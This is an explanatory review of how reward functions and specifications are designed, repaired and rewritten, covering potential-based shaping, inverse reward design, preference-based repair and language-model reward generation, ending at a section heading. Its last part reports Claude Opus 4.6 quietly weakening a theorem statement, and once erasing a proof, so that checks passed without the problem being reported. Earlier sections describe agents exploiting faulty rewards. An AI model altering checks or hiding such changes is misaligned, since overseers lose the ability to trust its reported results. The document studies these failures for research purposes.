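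Their proof treats the current subgoal as part of the state. When the subgoal changes, the arrival term should therefore use the new subgoal's score, because the software will subtract that score at the next step, but the algorithm uses the old subgoal's score. Suppose a completed subgoal scores 1, an incomplete one scores 0, and the potential is zero at the goal. The agent enters B under the subgoal "reach B" and earns 0.9. The subgoal then switches to "reach the goal", for which B scores 0, so the agent loses no reward by going back to A. If the model then issues "reach B" again, the agent can collect another 0.9. Looping is worth 4.74 and finishing is worth 4.5, so the agent does better by looping, which potentials were supposed to prevent. Using the new subgoal's score on arrival would fix this.

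The numerical check by Hounwanou and colleagues has a related gap. It uses a three-state world in which the best policy reaches the last state in two steps, for a return of 0.9. With a potential of 1 everywhere, they report a shaped return of 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81. The 0.81 is the leftover that Grześ described, though Hounwanou and colleagues say it vanishes. None of their four test potentials changed the best policy, but a potential of −2 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would have. Finishing would then be worth −0.72, which is worse than the roughly −0.47 from moving between the first two states forever.

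They switched shaping off in their only training experiment because scoring every step would have taken weeks on their hardware. *HarnessMDP* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to control the software around a language-model agent, states a correct theorem for finite runs, with the final potential fixed at zero. Its experiments also set every other potential to zero, so they do not test shaping either.

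Müller and Kudenko (2026) provide better evidence in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. Their software has a small vision-language model compare pairs of images of a simulated robot arm and pick the one closer to the goal. It trains a scoring function on the answers and uses the scores as a potential, which it sets to zero in terminal states. It also recalculates the bonuses for stored experience whenever the potential changes. The true reward is 1 for each step that the object is in its goal position.

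The researchers compared the potential-based bonus with adding the same kind of learned score directly to the true reward. They tested both on five tasks, with five training runs each. The two methods gave similar improvements on opening a window and opening a microwave. On the other three tasks, the direct bonus interfered with learning good policies, while the potential-based bonus improved on the sparse reward in all five. The model's answers were often poor. In two further tasks they were no better than chance, but agents trained with the potential-based bonus still did slightly better than agents with no bonus.

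Müller and Kudenko then replaced the model with artificial answers of known accuracy, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level to open a door. When every answer was wrong, the potential rewarded the arm for avoiding the goal. These agents were slower than unshaped ones at first, but they still learned to earn the true reward and eventually did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misdirected bonuses may have made the agents explore more. Clear gains in speed began at 60% accuracy.

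### What training actually finds

The theorem concerns the ranking of policies, and a learner with limited time may not find the best one. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that for standard learners that store a table of Q-values, a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates. The ideal potential for a state is the best return available from it, which in the small example is 3.6 at A and 4 at B. With those potentials, each correct move has a shaped reward of 0, and turning back from B has an immediate shaped reward of −0.76. But when initial estimates are too low, a learner can take time exponential in the size of the problem to reach a goal for the first time.

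With several learners, shaping can change the final result even though the theorem holds. Devlin and Kudenko tested a game in which one agent's first move either secures a payoff of 5 or leads to a second stage, where both agents gain 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 otherwise. The agents learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time without shaping, and more often with random potentials. Shaping didn't change the game's equilibria (outcomes from which neither agent would gain by changing its policy alone), but it changed how the agents explored and which equilibrium they reached.

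A single agent faces a similar choice whenever several policies are equally good, as they are for the office robot. If the potential is higher in the corridor leading to desk 1, all three deliveries remain equally good, but a robot that follows the bonus will probably find desk 1 first and then have no reason to try the others. The potential can therefore determine whether the person at desk 3 ever gets a cup, and comparing the two rewards' optimal policies would not reveal this effect.

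### Preserving the designer's mistakes

Some people in the Hungry Thirsty study added guidance that changed the task. If they had started from the simple count of fed steps and expressed their guidance as potentials, the best policies would have stayed the same.

Adding shaping afterwards would not have fixed the reward of the participant who had made drinking forever the best policy. A potential that rises towards the food might lead the agent to try eating sooner, but it would lower the return of every policy by the same constant, so drinking forever would still be best by the same margin. Correcting the reward means changing how it ranks policies, and that requires evidence about what the designer wants.

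## Can a wrong reward be repaired from evidence about the designer?

Even a wrong reward is evidence of what its designer wanted, because they chose it when it seemed to work in some setting. The designer can also usually say which of two runs they prefer. Software can use either kind of evidence to repair the reward, but it needs a model of how people write rewards or compare runs. If that model is wrong, the repair can introduce new mistakes.

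### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the environments in which the designer tested the reward. In its example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests her reward on maps of dirt and grass, and it works. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never considered and her reward does not penalise. If the shortest route crosses the lava, a robot that takes the reward literally will drive through it.

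Inverse reward design infers what Alice wanted from what she wrote. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she values in the training environment. Suppose rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on each terrain. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, M̃ the training environment, and φ̃ the average feature totals of a robot that follows w̃ there. The probability that her true weights are w is then

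P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, using the feature totals each would produce. Dividing by Z(w) means a candidate w gains support only if Alice's reward does better under it than the alternatives would.

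For example, suppose the training map offers a route of six dirt steps and a shortcut of three grass steps, and the reward Alice writes leads the robot to take the dirt route. Each dirt step is worth −1 to her. If each grass step is worth −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the shortcut −9. If each grass step is worth −1, the shortcut is worth −3. Assume that β is 1, and that half of the rewards she could have written lead to the dirt route and half to the shortcut. Her choice of reward then has a probability of 95% under the first hypothesis and 5% under the second, so it favors the first, that she dislikes grass, by about 20 to 1.

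No route on the training map crosses lava, so the formula always multiplies the lava weight by zero. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore don't change. Alice's reward gives lava a weight of zero, but the robot now treats that zero as uninformative.

The robot also needs a way to act on its uncertainty. Suppose a lava step could be worth −10, 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a new map has a direct route (three dirt steps and one lava step) and a detour (eight dirt steps).

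| Route | Lava worth −10 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −13 | −3 | 7 | −3 | −13 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it sample reward weights from the distribution and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the samples, which is the detour. In their simulations, this robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate feature for each terrain. In a harder version, it had 50 raw sensor readings and no indicator for lava. It still did well when Alice's reward was a linear function of those readings, but much worse when a classifier first sorted each patch of ground into dirt, grass or target. The classifier made Alice's reward non-linear in the readings, so it was harder to infer a linear reward that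 matched the behaviour and to estimate its uncertainty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold. The worst case also depends on the reference point the robot uses to score routes. If it measures both routes relative to the direct one, the direct route scores 0 in every column and the detour scores 5, −5 and −15, so the robot follows the same rule and goes through the lava. The researchers tried several reference points and got the best results with the average features from training. They suspect this worked because their test maps resembled the training maps.

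### Trusting the designer to have tested it

Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the training environment and that the robot knows which environment that was. It also assumes that the candidate rewards include the true one, or something close to it, and that the designer's errors are not systematic. Common practice gives the first assumption some support. The designers surveyed in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* kept adjusting their reward weights until the trained policy satisfied them, so their final rewards presumably worked on the roads they had simulated.

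Inverse reward design assumes that a designer's reward leads to roughly the intended behavior in the environment it was written for. The Hungry Thirsty study suggests this assumption can fail, since many participants chose a reward whose best policy was wrong on the grid they were working with. One such reward made drinking forever optimal, and inverse reward design would treat it as evidence that the designer wanted the agent to drink forever.

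Later work tries to get better evidence from designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets people write a separate reward for each environment and combines the results with the same kind of inference. In a user study with grid worlds, this took people less time than tuning one reward for all the environments, and the resulting reward lost less return. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has software propose the next environment for the designer. In simulated tests, its choices led to better rewards than random or difficult environments did, and some of the useful environments had looked easy. A tool like this could show Alice a map with lava while she can still change her reward, if its supply of maps includes one.

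### Correcting a reward from comparisons

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) is meant for rewards that fail even where the designer expected them to work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues released it in October 2025 and have since revised it. PBRR keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g for each transition from a state s to a state s′ by an action a:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_written(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′).

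Any true reward can take this form. The hope is that a few transitions need correcting and the rest can stay as they are. PBRR looks for them as follows:

1. Train a policy on the current reward r̂.
2. Sample k runs from this policy and k from a fixed reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
3. Ask a person which run is better in each of the k² pairs.
4. Fit g again to all the answers so far, and repeat.

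The model of the person is the usual one for such data. The probability that they prefer run τ₁ to run τ₂ is σ(r̂(τ₁) − r̂(τ₂)), where r̂(τ) is the return of a run and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Let D⁺ be the pairs that the written reward already ranked as the person did, and D⁻ the other pairs. PBRR chooses g to minimise

L_pref + λ₁ · mean over D⁺ of [g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)²] + λ₂ · mean over D⁻ of g(τ_preferred)²,

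where L_pref is small when r̂ makes the person's answers probable, and g(τ) is the total correction to a run. The first term protects the person's answers. The second protects the written reward where the person agreed with it. The third keeps the method from inflating the runs that the person preferred, and a case with four options shows why that matters. C is what the reference policy does.

| Option | Written reward | True reward, first case | True reward, second case |
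|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| C (reference) | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The agent first chooses A, but the person prefers C to A. Raising C's reward above 10 would match this preference, but the agent would then copy the reference policy. Lowering A's reward below 4 would also match it, and the agent would then choose B, the best option in the first case. The third term favours lowering A's reward.

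In the second case the agent also moves to B, and the person prefers B to C, as the written reward predicted. The reward needs no further correction, so the agent never tries D. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a small example of each case, one in which a single comparison leads to the best policy and one in which PBRR stops before reaching it.

Both penalties apply to the total for a run, so g can raise one step and lower another in the same run without penalty. Each penalty's weight is 10 divided by the number of pairs in D⁺. The weights therefore shrink as D⁺ grows, and the penalties protect a written reward longest when it is nearly always wrong.

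### What the theorems cover

One theorem shows that the total return PBRR loses over T rounds, compared with the best policy, grows no faster than roughly √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The theorem requires the true return of a run to be a linear function of known features, and the answers to follow the probability formula above. It also applies to a variant that sometimes drops the reference policy and compares the two plausible policies whose difference is most uncertain. This exploration could lead the agent to try D.

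Finding such a pair is intractable when the reward is a neural network, so the variant that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested on realistic tasks always uses the reference policy. The bound does not cover this variant, but its loss grew more slowly than √T when they tested it in three random worlds with six states each. To get this result, they had to make the method far more confident than the theorem allows, because otherwise it would never have ruled out any policy.

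The other theorem concerns the version they tested. If the policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true return is at least that of the reference policy. This requires the person to compare, without error, every pair of runs that the two policies can produce. The person must compare them by regret, which is the return a run's decisions gave up relative to the best decisions available, and r̂ must agree with every answer.

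The proof starts with a policy that is optimal under r̂. Each of its runs ranks at least as high under r̂ as any run of the reference policy. Since r̂ ranks each pair as the person did, the same holds under the true reward, so the policy's average true reward is at least as high as the reference policy's.

The theorem does not guarantee that the policy will converge, and its guarantee is weak when the reference policy is poor. It implies that r̂ and the true reward are unhackable, but only over a set of two policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the tested version as covered by this analysis. Its algorithm matches the analysis, but its simulated answers do not, because they contain random errors and depend on total reward instead of regret.

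### Four faulty rewards

The experiments used four tasks with known faults in the written reward.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set lockdown levels in a pandemic | It omits the political cost, so strict lockdowns continue when few people are infected | Imitates real government strategies | 6,241 |
| Give insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes | It puts the cost of treatment before the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a hand-tuned controller | 1,521 |
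| Control automated cars joining a highway | It rewards average speed, so the cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human driving | 361 |
| Water every tomato in a small garden | Standing at a sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered | Learned to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

Software, rather than people, answered these questions using the true reward, which the repair method could not see. Some competing methods learned a reward from comparisons alone, some kept the policy close to the reference policy, and others learned a correction in a different way.

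Over three training runs per task, PBRR was ahead of every competitor after two updates, except in the traffic task, where it tied with a method that learned from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat all of them in every task. The revised paper adds six runs of PBRR and the four competitors that learn from comparisons. PBRR was significantly better than each competitor in at least one round of every task except traffic, and no competitor was significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons began. Removing the two penalties made the results worse and less stable in all four tasks.

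The written reward has to contain some information about the task. When the researchers replaced it with a random neural network, PBRR did not learn to water the tomatoes well, but using a random reference policy made little difference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their approach never uses privileged information, but they chose its learning rate and network size using runs that a real designer would not have, from a policy trained on the true reward. The methods that learn a reward from scratch were tuned with the same help, so the comparison with them is still fair.

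Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained new policies on the repaired rewards, for longer than during the repair. True performance improved in the pandemic task and held steady in traffic, but eventually declined in the glucose task. The repaired glucose reward must still have been wrong about behaviour that policies learn only with longer training, and no comparison had included that behaviour. New comparisons might have revealed the error. The researchers recommend training new policies for about as long as the repair did, which in effect makes the length of training part of the specification.

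### A correction with a cap

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also add a learned correction to a written reward, but they fit it to the comparisons without PBRR's penalties. They rescale the written reward to have a standard deviation of 1 and limit the correction at each step to between −1 and 1. If the rescaled rewards for two steps differ by more than 2, no set of comparisons can reverse their order, even if the designer ranked them wrongly.

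On two simulated robot-arm tasks, the written rewards alone led to success rates of at most 60%, and adding the correction raised this to 100%. The method also reached 100% with the sign of the written reward reversed. The correction network receives the written reward as an input, so it can learn that low values are good. The reversed reward was therefore still useful as data, even though it described the opposite of the task.

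Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that the method failed in the tomato garden because it compared only runs of its own policy, all of which headed for the sprinkler. Runs that passed more tomatoes on the way won their comparisons, so the correction rewarded those tomatoes, and the agent never explored the rest of the garden. The sprinkler led the agent away from its task, whereas the rewards that Cao and colleagues wrote were mostly a good guide to what the arm was meant to do. A designer who doesn't know how wrong the reward is should probably prefer comparisons with an outside policy.

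### When people give the answers

Simulated answers are common even in studies with human participants. Muslimani and colleagues asked practitioners to satisfy a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, but generated that ranking from the task's own measure of success. Real people make mistakes, and a small increase in the error rate can greatly reduce success. In a button-pressing task, Cao and colleagues found that a hand-written reward plus a correction succeeded 99% of the time when 10% of answers were wrong, but only 46% of the time when 15% were wrong. The success rate of learning from comparisons alone fell from 16% to 2%.

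These mistakes were random, whereas people may depart from the assumed model in consistent ways. Researchers in this area often show people short clips and assume that they prefer the one with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that people's answers are better predicted by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, but they expect most people to prefer the second. Software built on the assumption that people compare totals could conclude from this answer that scraping a wall is good.

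Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing whole runs, whose totals include the crash. But in the glucose task they had to cut the runs into thirds to save memory, so the argument does not fully apply.

People's answers also depend on how they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and then asked them to compare paths. Showing each path's total score or its regret shifted answers towards whichever measure was shown. Training people to use one of the measures had the same effect, and rewording the question sometimes did too. The rules were the same for everyone, so the differences came from the method of asking. People trained to judge by regret did not keep doing so in a new game, possibly because they were tired. Hatgis-Kessell and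 colleagues recommend treating such answers as survey measurements, which depend on the questionnaire.

This complicates the only test Cao and colleagues ran with real people. Five volunteers answered 400 questions about a robot arm opening a window, and the arm learned faster with a written reward than without one. But the screen showed each clip's cumulative reward as a "soft reference", so the volunteers may have relied partly on a number that a real designer would not have.

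People's opinion of the agent can also affect which behavior they prefer. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some participants a video of a self-driving car behaving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared faster drives with more cautious ones, all of them legal. Those who had seen the crash chose caution more often (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. This effect could cause problems for PBRR because it keeps the answers from every round. Someone who has just watched the cars block a ramp may reject a bold merge that they would accept from a better policy in a later round, and g has to fit both answers.

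Some preferences cannot be fitted at all. Suppose the office robot's designer prefers a week of deliveries divided equally among the three desks to a week spent entirely at any one of them. No reward that depends only on the desk can fit all three preferences, so PBRR might lower the reward for desk 1, then desk 2, then desk 3, without ever reaching a stable reward.

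## What happens when a language model rewrites the reward function?

PBRR only adds corrections to the written reward, but a language model can rewrite the whole reward as a program, which can keep track of the office robot's past deliveries. The model can also change anything else about the reward, and methods of this kind give no proof of how the new version relates to the old one. They train a policy on each version and measure what it does, so any evidence that the rewrite preserves what the designer meant depends on that measurement.

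### From a sentence to a trained policy

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, set the pattern for this work. Their software runs the following loop:

1. The user supplies a sentence describing the task and the source code of a simulated environment, without its reward. The code shows the language model which quantities a reward can use, such as the positions of a robot's fingertips.
2. The model, originally GPT-4, writes 16 candidate rewards as Python functions. Each function returns a total and its separate components, such as one for distance and one for rotation.
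3. Learning software trains a policy on every candidate that runs without errors.
4. A fitness function F scores the policies, and the software keeps the reward whose policy scored highest.
5. The model receives the winning code, with a record of how F and each component changed during training, and writes 16 new candidates. The search ends after five rounds.

The record of components matters because researchers can tell from F that a reward failed, but not which part was at fault. When they sent back only the values of F, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%. With the full record, the generated rewards beat rewards written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The learning settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, so the comparison did not favour the generated ones.

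*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relied less on search and more on human feedback. A language model writes one reward function from a compact outline of the environment. After training, a person watches videos of the policy and comments in ordinary language, and the model revises the code. Even without comments, the rewards did about as well as expert-written ones, or better, on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. Comments helped when the instructions left something out. When a four-legged robot learned to "lie down" the wrong way up, a user said which way its torso should face, and the next version corrected the mistake.

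### The measure that picks the winner

If A(R) is the policy that training produces from reward R, the search is looking for

R* = argmax_R F(A(R)).

The reward is only a means to a high score on F. F determines which candidate survives, so it is the specification in practice. The task description influences what the model writes, but not which candidate wins. Suppose the description for the office robot says to serve all three desks, while F measures the share of cups that reach any desk. One candidate produces a robot that delivers 95% of cups, all to desk 1, and another produces one that delivers 90%, spread across the three desks. The search keeps the first candidate and builds the next round on its code.

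Separating the two functions helps because F does not have to guide learning, so it can be simple. In Hungry Thirsty, the designer could use the number of fed steps as F and let the model try extra rewards for drinking. A reward that taught the agent to drink forever would then score poorly on F. Generated rewards can also differ greatly from human ones without harm. Ma, Liang and colleagues found a few that correlated negatively with the experts' rewards but scored much better on F.

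The advantage disappears when F omits something the designer cares about. Xie and colleagues describe a robot that opens a cabinet by pulling the edge of the door instead of the handle, which may damage both the cabinet and the robot. This would pass a measure that checks only whether the door is open. A success rate also treats all failures as equal. In the lunar lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, the expert preferred a quick crash to a long hover that inevitably ended in a crash, because it saves fuel. A success rate would score both as zero.

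Eureka used an F that the benchmark designers had already written, which Ma, Liang and colleagues acknowledge "may not fully align with human intent". Many later systems changed the search but kept this arrangement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes one system that splices components of one reward into another, and a second system that starts each new policy from a blend of the previous best policy and a random one. LIMEN, the system in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026), lets the model rewrite both the agent's observations and its reward, then selects the candidate with the highest average success rate. *RF-Agent* (2026) reran REvolve, a method designed around human feedback, with automated feedback instead.

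Some recent systems have a language model write F too. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) object that Eureka cannot define good performance on its own. Their system, LEARN-Opt, derives its metrics from a written description of the task. They report results comparable to Eureka's or better, although the average candidate failed and finding a good one took several runs. The designer no longer has to write a metric, but the metric can include only what the model infers from the description.

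*Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) includes a small Eureka-style search run with GPT-6 Astra. The agent first builds the simulated task and a policy evaluator, and both stay fixed while it searches for a reward. A designer could therefore read one evaluator before the search begins instead of every candidate reward. This would be worth doing because an agent that misunderstood the task could build the same mistake into the simulation, the evaluator and the reward, and the scores would still be high.

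### Debugging a generated reward

Wang and colleagues add a step that Eureka lacks, a diagnosis of why a reward failed. Their paper came out in May 2026, and they have since revised it. Most of their tasks are small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8 the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. KeyCorridor also requires it to navigate a corridor, and LavaGap requires it to get past lava. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the rewards, which failed in three ways:

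- **Reward flooding.** Small payments at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One reward paid 0.02 for each step forward, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time.
- **Misread interface.** The code misuses the environment, for example by treating action 0 as a direction of travel when it means "turn left".
- **Weak shaping.** The bonuses are too small to guide learning. This was rarer and hard to distinguish from a failure of training.

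The software first trains an agent for 500 episodes. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns of possible flooding. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10%, it warns that the shaping may be too weak. The model receives the warning, the scores and its old code, and can revise the reward up to three times before a full training run of 3,000 episodes.

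In one DoorKey run, the first reward function gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps gave as much reward as opening the door. The agent succeeded 29% of the time. The next two versions dropped the reward for holding the key and rewarded exploration, which raised success to 67% and then 78%. The last version replaced the exploration bonuses with a penalty for going 60 steps without movement, and after full training the agent succeeded 99% of the time.

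The main results are averages over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | First generated reward | Refined reward | Hand-written bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The DoorKey gain is large and consistent. The KeyCorridor figure is much less stable, and five further runs of the same procedure averaged only 55.2%. On LavaGap, the agents did best with no added reward. Their success rate was ten points lower with the refined reward, which could be chance, and 26 points lower with the first generated reward, which is less likely to be chance. The LavaGap success rate also does not distinguish an agent that walks into lava from one that runs out of time.

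Wang and colleagues then tried to find out what had caused the gains.

| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Revision with scores, a list of common mistakes and specific warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Revision with scores and the list, but no specific warnings | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Revision with scores only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Best of three independent rewards | 92.3% | 60.1% |
| First generated reward, with as many training episodes as refinement used | 57.9% | 54.8% |
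| No added reward, with the same number of episodes | 4.7% | 12.9% |

Extra training clearly does not explain the results. The list of common mistakes appears to matter a lot, at least on KeyCorridor, but it is uncertain whether the specific warnings help. The gap between refinement and the best of three independent rewards could also be chance.

The list is also a problem for the main comparison, because the model did not have it when it wrote the first rewards. In a stricter test, the model had the list and a complete description of the interface from the start. This test compared each refined reward with the draft it came from, using three language models on two tasks. With Haiku, refinement raised DoorKey success from 79.2% to 94.6% but lowered KeyCorridor success from 52.1% to 46.5%. The best case was Claude Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 84.2% to 99.9%. None of the six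 differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The test therefore does not show that diagnosis helps a well-informed model, though with ten pairs of runs per comparison it could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The complete description also eliminated the detectable interface errors, so they came from the prompt rather than a fixed limit of the model. A simpler search generated two candidates, revised them using scores alone and kept the best of the four, with the same number of model calls and training episodes as refinement. It averaged 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, against 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with diagnosis, though neither difference was significant.

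### When the success measure is missing

The flooding rule checks for disagreement between the reward and the success rate, and it depends on the success rate being right. Wang and colleagues tried the method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, that learn to run or hop. These tasks have no success condition, so the software recorded a success rate of zero for every policy, while the average reward could be around 2,000. Each time, the software warned the model of reward hacking, and the model removed parts of the reward that had been working in response.

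The researchers replaced the rule with one that checks whether returns fall or stagnate during the trial. The false warnings stopped, but performance did not clearly improve. HalfCheetah averaged a return of 2,215, against 2,190 with the first generated reward. Hopper averaged 472, while agents that trained for longer on the standard reward reached 882. Hopper's reward had not been the main problem, which no rule in the software could have detected.

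The flooding rule can trigger by mistake even where success is well defined. An agent that has learned to collect the key but not yet to reach the goal also has a high reward and a low success rate. In a small test with three runs per version, removing the rule raised KeyCorridor success from 71% to 100%.

### Comparing rewards too early

Short trials are attractive because full training takes a lot of compute. LIMEN also discards candidates that do not reach a minimum success rate in a shortened run. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested when such early judgements are reliable. They saved a partly trained agent, briefly trained a separate copy of it on each candidate reward, and scored all the copies with the same success measure. Because the copies start with the same skills, differences in their scores come from the rewards or from chance.

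The main experiment compared three hand-built rewards for a simulated robot arm working with a cabinet. Early in training, the ranking was unstable or favoured a dense reward for initial progress. Later, a reward closer to the actual task consistently ranked first. An arm that cannot yet reach the cabinet gives little evidence about which reward is better for opening it. A search that relies on short trials from scratch may therefore discard the reward that would work best for a more skilled agent.

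Training briefly with the dense reward and then switching to the task-like reward gave a peak success score of 0.389, compared with 0.215 for using the task-like reward throughout. By the end of training, the scores had fallen to 0.163 and 0.022, respectively. The comparison of peaks is partly unfair because the switching method uses extra training to test the copies. With the same extra training, the task-like reward alone reached a peak of 0.339, but its final score was 0.019. These are averages of eight runs that varied widely.

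Wu and colleagues also tried two sets of rewards written by a language model. The same warm-up raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 in the first set, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 in the second. They then chose a schedule using some runs and tested it on others, with a result of 0.800 for the first set. For the second, the paper reports 0.298 in one table and 0.125 in another, so the benefit there is unclear. On a cube-stacking task, every candidate failed, so they could not be ranked.

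A reward that passes this procedure can be trusted to raise the success measure for an agent at a particular stage of training. The procedure cannot detect a fault in the success measure itself, because it uses that measure to score every copy.

### Asking people about the behaviour

Several studies have evaluated generated rewards using human judgements as well as a score. Ma, Liang and colleagues showed 20 people videos of two simulated humanoids running. One had learned from the reward that scored best on F, and the other from a reward revised in response to a person's comments. The second ran a little more slowly, but a large majority preferred it, and the researchers describe its gait as safer and more stable.

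Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) started without an F in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. They wanted a racing-game agent that would "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". In each of four rounds, a language model wrote ten rewards and the software trained agents on five of them. A vision-language model then compared the agents in pairs to choose the best, and one of the researchers commented on that agent.

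The researchers still needed numerical measures to evaluate the finished agents. They disqualified any agent that spent too long off the track or in contact with other cars, using limits taken from an existing expert-designed agent. They found the off-track limit necessary because some agents had gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. A measure based only on race results and collisions would have scored these agents well, and the researchers had to see the agents race to know that it needed an off-track limit.

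All ten finished agents stayed within the limits when a person had commented on each round. When a language model wrote the comments instead, only three of ten did. Yet when comparing agents, the automated judge that picked the winners agreed with people 74% of the time, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (79%). This may be because a judge can pick the better of two agents even when both break the rules, whereas a commenter can point out what both are doing wrong.

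A language model can also lose preferences that the designer has written down. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, gave GPT-4o a task and instructions on how to do it, but withheld the fitness function until the final evaluation. In a simulated kitchen, the agent had to make a salad and chop the ingredients in a requested order. Of the ordinary generated rewards whose policies finished the salad, only 10% produced that order. A success measure based on finished salads would have accepted the other 90%.

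The researchers' method has the model write separate rewards for choosing the next subtask and for carrying it out. In the kitchen, where only the choice of subtask needed a new reward, 93% of the successful policies followed the order. People who watched videos of the kitchen agents rated how well they followed the instruction on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.47 for the new method and 1.70 for ordinary rewards. An ordinary reward could have expressed the chopping order, so the fault was in the code the model wrote. In another simulated home, the instruction was to keep away from a stool on the way to pick up or put down an egg. The ordinary rewards penalised being close to the stool only when the agent picked up or put down the egg. On average, the resulting agents were worse at avoiding the stool than agents with no reward for avoiding it.

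Such experiments test preferences that somebody wrote down, and the raters judged the agents against the written text. A preference missing from both the description and F is harder to study. In one example, the robot lay down the wrong way up, and the user stated the preference only after watching the video. But this was a single demonstration in which the researchers played the user. The comparison of running humanoids involved only two finished policies, so it does not show whether successive rounds of search moved the behaviour towards or away from what people wanted.

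## What happens when a language model rewrites a formal or written specification?

Testing what a rewritten reward does requires training a policy on it. Formal specifications allow a quicker test, because a computer can check a proof that a program satisfies them. But the check covers only the statement the computer receives, and a language model can make a proof easier by changing what has to be proved.

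### A weakened theorem

In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes a proof that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for one stage of a compiler. The stage rewrites programs so that every intermediate result has a name, and the proof had to show that this does not change what a program does. Claude wrote it in Rocq, a language in which a computer checks every step, and produced about 7,800 lines in roughly 96 hours under Paraskevopoulou's guidance.

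Part of the task concerned programs that run forever. The standard technique gives a program some units of "fuel" and uses them up as the program runs. The theorem should state that if the original program runs out after starting with f units, the compiled program runs out after starting with some amount f′, where

f′ ≥ f.

A program that runs forever exhausts any amount of fuel, so under this theorem its compiled version must do the same.

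The technique fails here because this stage can shorten programs. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source language but only two after compilation, so two units of fuel are enough for the compiled version but not for the original. Claude deleted the bound on the fuel from the statement and set the amount to zero, without reporting the problem. Any program runs out of fuel if it starts with none, so without the bound this part of the theorem would hold for any compiler, even one that made programs that run forever stop.

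Rocq could not detect the change, because it checks a proof against the statement in the file, not the one somebody wanted. The change was found only during work on the top-level theorem. If no later step had exposed it, someone would have had to notice it by rereading the statement, which would be hard in a project where the human wrote 114 prompts and Claude made more than 1,200 edits. On another occasion, Paraskevopoulou had to tell Claude, "It compiled because you erased the proof."

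The finished theorem covers only programs that terminate, so it is also weaker than the original goal. But this time Paraskevopoulou knew about the restriction and accepted it. Claude had by then explained the obstacle and produced a counterexample, which shows that it could report the problem.

### When the program may be wrong

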